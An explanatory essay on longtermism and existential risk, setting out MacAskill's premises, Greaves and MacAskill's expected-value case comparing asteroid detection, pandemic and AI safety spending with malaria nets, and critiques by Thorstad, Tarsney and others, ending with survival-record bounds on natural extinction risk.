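# Longtermism, existential risk and the objection that it neglects nearer natural threats

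## What longtermism says and what counts as an existential risk

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. "Long-run" here means thousands or millions of years, far longer than the five or ten usually considered long-term in politics. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017, and much of the work on it has come from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to help others. The idea itself is older. Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, argued in 1984 that human extinction would be far worse than most people suppose. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should try to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

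Many longtermists conclude that the best way to benefit the far future is to help prevent human extinction, and that the main threats are human inventions such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Critics who worry about volcanoes, natural pandemics and solar storms think these disasters are more probable and get too little attention because of this ranking.

### The three premises

In *The Case for Longtermism*, a New York Times article, MacAskill bases longtermism on three claims: future people count morally, there may be very many of them, and people alive now can affect how future people's lives go.

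The claim that future people count means that the date of a harm does not in itself affect how bad it is. MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the pieces on the path. If a child later cuts herself on the shards, her injury is just as bad in a century as it would be next week. The hiker still has good reason to worry less about the later injury if people may have stopped using the path by then, because that makes the harm less likely.

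The claim about numbers rests on simple arithmetic. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. MacAskill calculates that if humanity lasts that long, 99.5 percent of all years of human life are still to come, even if world population falls to a tenth of its present size. He does not predict that this will happen, and the premise requires only a decent chance of it.

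It is harder to show that anyone can affect those lives, and MacAskill writes that this was his biggest reservation. Most of what people do today will have no predictable effect in a thousand years, so he looks for exceptions. Two examples are emitting greenhouse gases, which can affect the environment for hundreds of thousands of years, and a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovered. Extinction is the clearest case because it cannot be undone.

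In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book-length case for longtermism, Plant (2023) objects that the three claims do not establish the conclusion. He argues that philosophers also matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody infers that their welfare is a key moral priority. He is right about the logic, because showing that we can help a large group does not show that helping them is a priority. We also need to compare how much good an effort does for future people with how much it would do for somebody else.

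Plant also doubts that "future people count" is as uncontroversial as it sounds. Unlike people who live far away today, most people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they ever exist depends on what we choose. Many philosophers think that we should make people happy but that making more happy people is morally neutral. On that view, we have much less reason to mourn generations that never come to be. Another difficulty is the non-identity problem. A policy that changes who meets whom also changes which children they have, so a better policy gives the far future different people instead of improving life for anyone in particular. Plant reports that MacAskill responds by adopting roughly the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, whoever enjoys it. Philosophers still dispute that view, and Plant objects that a book for the general public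 should not present premises that may depend on it as simple and uncontroversial.

### Moderate and strong longtermism

MacAskill's definition makes the long-run future *a* key priority, which leaves room for others, and he stresses that these priorities often coincide. Burning less fossil fuel, for example, would spare future generations some warming and would also reduce air pollution, which now causes millions of early deaths a year. Strong longtermism makes the much bolder claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it in *The case for strong longtermism*, where they separate a thesis about which options are best from a thesis about what people ought to do.

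Their "axiological" thesis is about what is best (axiology is the theory of value). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts at some surprisingly distant date, and they suggest 100 years after the decision. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a person should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

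In an invented example, a government can fund either clinics that do 10 units of good this century and none later, or a safeguard against extinction that does 1 unit this century and, allowing for the chance that it fails, 1,000 units afterward. The safeguard does more good in total, 1,001 units to 10. An official who considered only the far future would still choose correctly, because nearly all of the safeguard's value lies there. Strong longtermists think major real-world choices are like this one. Their critics dispute the far-future estimate, here 1,000 units.

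Greaves and MacAskill claim that the best options for the far future do many times more good than the best options for the near future, without claiming that near-term benefits are small. On the figures they use, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions saves a life for around $4,000, which they take as roughly the most that money can do in the near future. They judge options by what people could reasonably expect at the time of the decision, so a sensible precaution against a disaster that never comes still counts as a good choice.

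The "deontic" thesis, about what people ought to do, does not follow automatically. A consequentialist, who thinks the right act is whichever has the best results, will accept it at once. Many people instead think that some acts are wrong even when they would do good, and that everyone may give extra weight to their own life and family. Greaves and MacAskill respond with an argument from high stakes. They claim that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral prohibition applies, and that choices about charitable spending and careers meet these conditions. They do not think the argument licenses atrocities, since some prohibitions may hold however high the stakes.

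In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make prohibitions and personal permissions insignificant. He also argues that the non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for denying that the value of improving the far future creates a duty to do so. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would undermine the duty to act on climate change, since any serious climate policy also changes which people will exist, yet governments plainly ought to act. A related worry is that a tiny expected benefit to each of very many people cannot create a duty. As counterexamples, they offer a Briton in the Second World War deciding whether to fight and a citizen deciding whether to vote. But they concede in a note that none of these cases involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and a donor who moves money from present patients to the far future may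 be giving up such a chance. Strong longtermism's claim that improving the far future is obligatory looks less secure than its claim that doing so is best.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

Longtermist writing is mostly about extinction, but the term it usually uses, "existential risk", is broader. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The review article *Extinction of the human species* gives his definition and notes that it also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's shorter definition of a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord adds that he thinks animals matter too, as would any successors to our species.

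Bostrom and Ord word their definitions differently, but both describe an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of bad future in which humanity gets stuck. Humans may die out, they may survive without civilisation and with no way to rebuild it, or civilisation may survive in a terrible form that it cannot escape, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. "Potential" is hard to define, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines rival definitions of such a catastrophe, including one in terms of extinction alone.

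A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity can recover from it. Permanence, more than the number of dead, makes such a disaster existential. For example, in a world of 8 billion people, one disaster might kill 90 percent and leave 800 million survivors who rebuild over the following centuries, while another might kill everybody. The second causes about a ninth more deaths, 8 billion against 7.2 billion. To a longtermist the gap is vastly larger, because the second disaster ends human history, which would resume after the first, perhaps a few centuries late.

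Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made the point with three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. The ranking is easy. Parfit asked where the bigger gap lies. Most people, he thought, would put it between peace and the 99 percent war, which is where nearly all the deaths are. He believed that the gap between 99 and 100 percent is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. (With 5,000 years behind us and a billion ahead, it comes to a little over four tenths of a second.)

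Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction prevents. People who care little about total happiness would regret the loss of future science, art and progress towards a just world. Doubts about whether hypothetical people matter weaken this second reason less, because it concerns unfinished projects. Someone who gives little weight to either loss will agree with the majority that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

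The comparison also assumes that the surviving 1 percent would recover. If they could not, the 99 percent war would cause almost as great a loss as the total one, and most of the harm would lie in the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. How well survivors could rebuild is a factual question, and it matters as much for a huge eruption as for a war.

### Natural and human-made risks

Parfit's reasoning applies whatever the cause of extinction, since an asteroid that killed everyone would close off the same future as a war that did. The distinction between natural and human-made risks matters when people ask which disasters are likely and preventable enough to work on. A natural risk is one that does not originate in human action, such as an eruption, an asteroid impact, a solar storm or a naturally arising pandemic. Human-made risks, which come from human action or technology,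 include nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

Sorting risks by origin puts climate change among the human-made ones, even though people experience it as floods, storms and heatwaves. Critics of longtermism often list it with the natural threats they think longtermists neglect. But showing that longtermists give climate change too little attention does not show how they treat natural threats such as volcanoes.

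Pandemics can be natural or human-made, depending on whether the virus jumped to humans from a wild animal or was modified in a laboratory. MacAskill thinks that engineered viruses could be much deadlier, because a designer could in theory combine the lethality of Ebola with the contagiousness of measles. A natural virus that escapes from a laboratory freezer is harder to classify. Human conduct also affects how far any outbreak goes. Maheshwari notes in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, that a pandemic too weak to ruin humanity's future by itself might still help cause a permanent collapse when combined with other risks that people had failed to reduce. Some defences work against both kinds of virus. The constant wastewater monitoring that MacAskill recommends, for example, would detect a new virus whatever its source, so it would be hard to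 count the spending on it as protection against only natural or only human-made threats.

### Expected value

Longtermists usually compare dangers that differ in both likelihood and size by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town faces a 10 percent chance of a flood that would kill 100 people and a 1 percent chance of a dam failure that would kill 5,000. The flood accounts for 10 expected deaths (0.10 × 100) and the dam failure for 50 (0.01 × 5,000). By this measure the dam failure is five times as great a danger, even though the flood is ten times as likely. But if raising the riverbank is cheap and repairing the dam is very expensive, the next pound may well save more lives at the river. Economists call the good that the next unit of money or attention would do its marginal value, which can be high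 even for a small problem.

Longtermists hold that extinction would be far worse than other disasters and that human-made dangers are the most likely to cause it. Their critics hold that eruptions, natural pandemics and solar storms are more likely, could do enormous harm, and get less preparation than they warrant. They argue that focusing on one kind of danger leaves humanity exposed to others.

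## The argument that the far future outweighs the present

Strong longtermists reach their conclusion by multiplying a very small change in the probability that humanity survives by a very large number of future people. Let L be the expected number of future people if humanity survives, and let d be the amount by which an act raises the probability of survival. The act then adds d × L lives in expectation. If the same money would save S lives today, the act does more good whenever d × L is greater than S.

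If 100 trillion people are yet to live, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million adds a million lives in expectation. Nobody would notice such a small change in risk, so the argument depends on how well anyone can estimate both the change and the number of future lives. The calculation also assumes the total view, on which a life that exists because humanity survived counts as much as a life that medicine saves today.

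### How many lives are at stake

Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10¹⁴ future lives (a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion) if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as other mammal species do. They assume a million years, or 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each. If people settle the solar system, the total rises to about 10²⁷, and if they settle the Milky Way, to 10³⁶. Including conscious minds run on computers, which would need less space and energy than bodies do, raises the Milky Way figure to 10⁴⁵.

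Bostrom makes the same kind of estimate. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) uses Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time per star, which assumes that future people use most of each star's energy for computation. The Milky Way has around 200 billion stars, so at that density it would hold 2 × 10³⁶ people at once.

These scenarios may never happen, but the expected number of future people is an average, and a small chance of an enormous total can dominate it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50 percent chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number. If the baseline is 10 billion people per century for a million years, a 1 percent chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by 100.

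Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable person's should be higher. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system and no chance of anything bigger. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes no space settlement and no digital minds. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call 10¹⁶ a typical lower-end figure. Most of the gap between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ comes from scenarios that nobody can test today, so Greaves and MacAskill run every calculation with all three estimates.

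### Asteroid detection against malaria nets

If bednets save one life for every $4,000 spent, $100 saves 0.025 lives. To improve on that, Greaves and MacAskill need a way to lower the risk of extinction at a known price. Their most careful example is looking for asteroids.

NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to track objects that pass near Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had found every asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide across 99 percent of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance that such an asteroid hits in the next 100 years at 1 in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would reduce that danger by 5 percent, through deflection or bunkers and stored food. Multiplying these three figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion, which the Global Priorities Institute's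 *Summary* of the paper also reports. Finding nearly all the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

On the main estimate of future lives, that $100 adds about 300,000 lives. On the low estimate it adds 0.3, which is still twelve times what the nets achieve. On the restricted estimate it adds 0.00003, and the nets do more than 800 times as much good. The two options break even at roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ future lives. At Greaves and Tarsney's figure of 10¹⁶, the nets do about nine times as much good.

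The money already spent looks much more effective. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that the original survey added 0.05 lives per $100 even on the restricted estimate, twice as many as the nets. Once astronomers had found most of the large asteroids, the marginal value of looking for the rest fell by a factor of nearly 2,000.

In one of their main worked cases for strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill recommend more spending on asteroid risk, the kind of natural threat that longtermists supposedly neglect. Their pandemic case also covers natural outbreaks, although they find engineered viruses more worrying. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction by 1 percent. For AI, they assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes.

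| Use of $100 | Lives if L = 10²⁴ | Lives if L = 10¹⁸ | Lives if L = 10¹⁴ | Future lives needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | |

The last column divides 0.025 by the drop in risk that $100 buys. The AI case requires only 25 billion future lives, about three times the number of people now alive, so it holds on almost any view about how long humanity will last. It also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety work achieves, and their 1 percent figure is a judgement. The asteroid case has better evidence, because astronomers can count asteroids, but it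 depends most on an enormous future.

### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk of extinction tends to make preventing it less valuable, whereas people who think extinction is likely usually conclude the reverse. He argues this without disputing the total view or expected value.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r that humanity dies out. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

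v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At an existential risk of 20 percent per century, the expected value of humanity's future is 4v, where v is the value of one century of human life. At 0.1 percent, it is 999v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Surviving it secures this century's value plus a chance at every later one:

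v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which is f × v. The risk has cancelled out.

With r at 20 percent and f at 10 percent, the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. Survival becomes two percentage points more likely and is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v, or a tenth of the value of a century. In a safer world with r at 2 percent, the same proportional cut makes survival 0.2 points more likely, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. The gains are equal because when the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but the expected future is smaller.

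Cutting the risk by a tenth may not be equally hard at 20 percent and at 2 percent, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of one percentage point. That comparison is less favorable to the pessimist, because a one-point cut is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent.

Later centuries may be better or more populous. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one, Thorstad finds that a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at 20 percent risk, where v is the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v. He also considers an act that lowers the risk by a tenth in every century for ever, which would be very hard for anyone alive now to achieve. At 20 percent risk, and with every century equally valuable, even that act is worth only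 five-ninths of a century.

This conflicts with the large numbers in the previous calculation. If each century has 10 billion lives and a 20 percent risk of extinction, survival is worth about 50 billion lives. To expect 10¹⁴ lives from a population of that size, a person has to believe that the risk will average about 0.01 percent per century.

Prevention may still be worth paying for. If 50 billion lives are at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that spending on AI risk saves 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bed nets. Their figures for asteroid detection imply about one life saved per $7 billion. Anyone who expects human-made risk to stay high forever therefore has much less reason to search for asteroids, because something else will probably end the future that the search protects. Thorstad concludes in *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, that prevention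 may be valuable but perhaps not astronomically so.

### The time of perils

Many longtermists reject the simple model's assumption that r is constant. They accept the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to avoid doing so.

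Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, with risk r in each, and the risk afterwards is r′. The safe future is worth v(1 − r′)/r′, and humanity reaches it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Cutting this century's risk by f raises that probability by f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. Thorstad's formula for the total gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − r′)/r′.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries and can never exceed v, but the part after it can be very large. Suppose r is 20 percent, f is 10 percent, the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent. The cut then makes the safe future 1.6 percentage points more likely. Since the safe future is worth 999v, the act gains about 16v, compared with 0.1v on the constant-risk model.

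| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The period of peril has to be short as well as temporary. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of death on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens today and might as well enjoy the time.

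Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall fast enough. Ord and Bostrom both hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how wisdom would make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. A united world, for instance, would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's, but India and China each already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so unity would make preventing extinction less than seven times as important to either of them as it is now.

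Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In his economic model, this spending drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while the risks that most worry longtermists come from technology. He adds that real governments may not spend as wisely as Aschenbrenner assumes. Safety research can also backfire, since a technique for pushing asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it.

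Bostrom suggests that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage other dangers. Thorstad mentions this suggestion in a note but sets it aside. On this view, humanity has to survive the transition to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, only once. Greaves and MacAskill argue that whoever controls such a system, or the system itself, could hold power for as long as civilisation lasts. A bad outcome would then be permanent, and after a good one civilisation would not face the same danger again every century.

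That would answer Thorstad only if the other risks fell too. Suppose AI makes up half of a 20 percent risk this century and then disappears as a threat, leaving 10 percent per century from everything else. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk would then be worth 0.2v, which is twice the original 0.1v but far below 16v. The AI would also have to make people much safer from engineered viruses and war, and nobody has shown that it would.

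A better reply is that even a small chance of the perils ending restores much of the value of prevention. A person might be 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent forever, and give only a 1 percent chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 percent. The expected value of the 10 percent cut would then be about 1.7v, seventeen times what it was without that doubt. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario the person thinks is unlikely.

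### Effects that fade

Tarsney also allows for later events that could cancel the effect of saving humanity today. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that was preserved. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a constant yearly rate, the chance that today's act still makes a difference after t years shrinks exponentially. He applies the rate only from a thousand years on, so his model allows for a time of perils before then.

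He compares $1 million spent on helping poor people now with $1 million spent on research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation. He is deliberately pessimistic about the research, supposing that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

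Thornley's *Summary* of the paper's later version gives the results. The public health spending produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of healthy life. If people settle other stars, the pandemic research does more good as long as nullifying events happen less than about once in 7,400 years (0.000135 a year). If people stay on Earth, nullifying events have to happen less than about once in 83 million years (0.000000012 a year).

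In his 2020 draft, Tarsney values life on Earth at 6 billion healthy years per year. Multiplying this by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 expected healthy years for each year that the effect lasts. At that rate, an Earth-bound civilisation would have to survive for about 83 million years, many times longer than a typical mammal species, for the total to reach 10,000 expected healthy years.

Settlement makes such a difference because the number of stars a civilisation reaches by spreading in all directions grows roughly with the cube of time. The total then depends on the fourth power of the rate, so in some ranges a rate ten times lower makes the research ten thousand times as valuable. Tarsney thinks the threshold of 0.000135 is near the high end of the plausible rates, which favours longtermism but does not establish it.

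Less pessimistic assumptions also make the Earth-bound case much stronger. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and a later Earth supports a hundred times as much value as it does now, the research is the better use of the money as long as nullifying events occur at a rate below about 0.006 a year, or roughly one every 170 years. Tarsney's pessimism about the future therefore matters less than his pessimism about what $1 million can do, and people can study the effect of the money.

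### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

When Tarsney includes his uncertainty about the future, the longtermist option has by far the higher expected value. In Thornley's example, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars. If they do, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events come no more than once in a million years, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports Bostrom's 10²⁵ lives. With these probabilities, the research has more than 100 billion times the expected value of the public health spending.

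If those last two chances are independent, the whole scenario has a probability of one in a trillion. The $1 million changes the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the probability that the money brings about this benefit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Tarsney concludes that the case is robust for people who always maximise expected value, and much less clear for people who distrust calculations like this one.

Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times more than the certain option, but the thousand people will almost certainly die without anyone else being saved. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always requires such gambles.

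Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that rejecting fanaticism creates its own problem. They imagine someone who starts with a certain, modest benefit and is repeatedly offered a slightly less likely but far larger one. Anyone who accepts every trade ends up with the fanatical gamble. To avoid that, a person must at some point refuse a slightly lower probability no matter how much larger the prize is, and that also looks unreasonable.

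Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities may not be so tiny. People wear a helmet to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and this isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They concede that the chance is much smaller for a single donor, since a gift of $10,000 would in proportion have a one-in-ten-billion chance.

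This reply helps the case for AI safety much more than the other cases. On their own figures, spending the whole $250 billion on health systems lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 2 million, and spending $1.2 billion on asteroids lowers it by one in 300 billion. So people who ignore very small probabilities will drop the long-term case for asteroid detection long before the case for AI safety, even though the asteroid numbers are better supported.

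### Cluelessness about remote effects

Some critics doubt that anyone can tell whether an act will make the far future better or worse. A shopping trip can delay a stranger, change whom she meets and so change which people exist centuries later. Nobody can know whether those people will do more good than the people who would otherwise have existed. Greaves and MacAskill answer that, as far as anyone can tell, such effects are equally likely to be good or bad, so they cancel out in expectation. They argue that AI safety research, however, has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think the research at least as likely to do harm as to succeed.

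Greaves and MacAskill's own example of medieval longtermists is more troubling. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill respond that a decision can only draw on what people know at the time, and that a sensible estimate already allows for possibilities nobody has thought of. This response shows that the medieval planners may have been rational, but it does little to show whether a longtermist plan will help.

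The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further, arguing that nobody can justifiably guess which of today's acts are more likely to have good effects than bad ones in a billion years, including preventing nuclear war or human extinction. He adds that, even where such a guess is possible, the chance of a good effect shrinks to almost nothing as uncertainties accumulate over that time.

Tarsney's model helps answer the second doubt, because it includes this kind of decay and the long-term option still sometimes comes out better. It also shows that longtermists need not look a billion years ahead, since the value of an act can build up over thousands or millions of years. The first doubt is harder to answer with a model. Tarsney assumes that a surviving civilisation is better than none, as do Greaves and MacAskill when they count lives saved from extinction. But the future might contain more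 misery than happiness, in which case survival could be bad. Greaves and MacAskill say that work on AI would still be worth doing in that case, since it can improve a civilisation that will exist either way.

Another objection is that the numbers are made up. *against longtermism*, a critic's blog post, quotes a calculation which assumes that research on better institutions would raise the wellbeing of an average future life under a world government by 0.1 percent, with a 0.1 percent chance that the effect lasts until civilisation ends. If there are a quadrillion future lives, a $10,000 grant for this research does as much good as saving 100 people, while spending the money on malaria nets would save about three. If both guesses are lowered to 0.01 percent, the grant does only as much good as saving one person, which is less than the nets do.

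Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this complaint. They calculate that to reject their AI case, a sceptic would have to believe that there will be only 10¹⁴ future lives, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and that $1 billion would remove just 0.001 percent of that risk. The money would then save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. They find that combination of beliefs unreasonable but admit that others disagree. They add that if the evidence is too weak to act on, a society could fund research into what works or save its money until a better opportunity appears. Both options make it harder to argue that nothing anyone does now can help the far future.

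### Possible people and discounting

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so the 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives that extinction would prevent do not count as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this weakens the case for preventing extinction. It weakens their AI case less, because a world under a bad AI or a permanent dictator could still contain vast numbers of people, whose lives would go badly.

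An even simpler way to avoid the conclusion is to discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come, as economists often do. At 1 percent a year, one life now counts as much as about 21,000 lives in a thousand years, and the whole of a steady future counts as much as about a century of the present. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting because a person's suffering is no less bad for coming later. Economists are more divided, and in a survey of specialists 38 percent agreed that the rate should be zero. Tarsney's nullifying events also make future benefits count for exponentially less, but the reason is that the benefits may never arrive, which philosophers who reject discounting accept.

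### What it takes to put existential risk first

Reducing existential risk takes priority over everything else only if the future is both valuable and long in expectation. For that, existential risk must fall steeply soon, or at least have a reasonable chance of doing so. People must also know of something they can do now that is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. If they are unwilling to act on tiny probabilities, it must lower the risk by enough for a cautious person to take seriously.

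The argument also requires additional money to do more good when spent on long-term projects than anywhere else. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. They say their argument depends on this neglect. They are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

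The argument itself does not favour human-made risks over natural ones. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety lowers existential risk more than 3 million times as much as $100 spent on finding asteroids. Almost all of that difference comes from their estimates of how likely each catastrophe is.

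## Why longtermists rank human-made dangers above natural ones

Longtermists think natural extinction is unlikely because humanity has survived eruptions, asteroids and plagues for about 200,000 years. If such dangers often wiped out species like ours, we would probably have died out long ago. This reasoning doesn't work for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because they are too new. Estimates of human-made risk therefore depend much more on judgement, and people differ enormously in theirs.

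### The survival record

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to calculate how high the natural risk of extinction could be. Their calculation covers every natural cause at once, including undiscovered dangers that a sum of separate estimates for asteroids, eruptions and other known dangers would leave out.

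If the yearly risk of natural extinction, μ, has stayed constant, the probability of humanity surviving t years is e^(−μt), where e ≈ 2.718. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 1-in-485-million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

To find an upper limit, they asked which rates would make so long a record extremely unlikely. A rate that gave humanity only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years satisfies

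e^(−200,000μ) = 1/1,000,000.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives 200,000μ = 13.8, so μ is 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,500 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round this to 1 in 14,000 and treat it as a near-certain limit. They also give a likely limit, which excludes only rates that gave humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving 200,000 years. In that case 200,000μ = 2.3, so μ is 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 a year, which matches their published figure.

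If μ is the yearly rate of natural extinction, the risk over a century is 1 − e^(−100μ), which is at most about 0.7 percent using the near-certain limit and 0.12 percent using the likely one. Longer records of survival give lower limits. A fossil from Morocco may show that our species is 315,000 years old, and the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about 2 million years.

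| Record of survival | Likely limit, per year | Likely limit, per century | Near-certain limit, per year | Near-certain limit, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

The longest record is also the most debatable, because several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years while the lineage as a whole survived.

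Strictly, these limits describe how surprising our survival would be at a given rate. To say how likely the true rate is to exceed a limit, we also need a view of how likely each rate was before looking at the record. Someone who started by treating every rate as equally likely would conclude that there is a one-in-ten chance the rate is above 1 in 87,000 a year. Their average estimate would be 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.05 percent per century. If the risk varied over time, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period.

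### Could the record be luck?

Only a species that has survived can study its own record of survival. If many species faced a high risk of extinction, the few that lasted long enough to develop science might all have long records of survival and wrongly conclude that they had been safe. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that even the survivors of a dangerous world should usually find that their species has a short history. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years, while science takes a million years to develop on average. Nearly all such species die out before producing a scientist. The rare exceptions develop science unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average, so scientists who find that their species has survived for 200,000 years can still infer that the risk was low.

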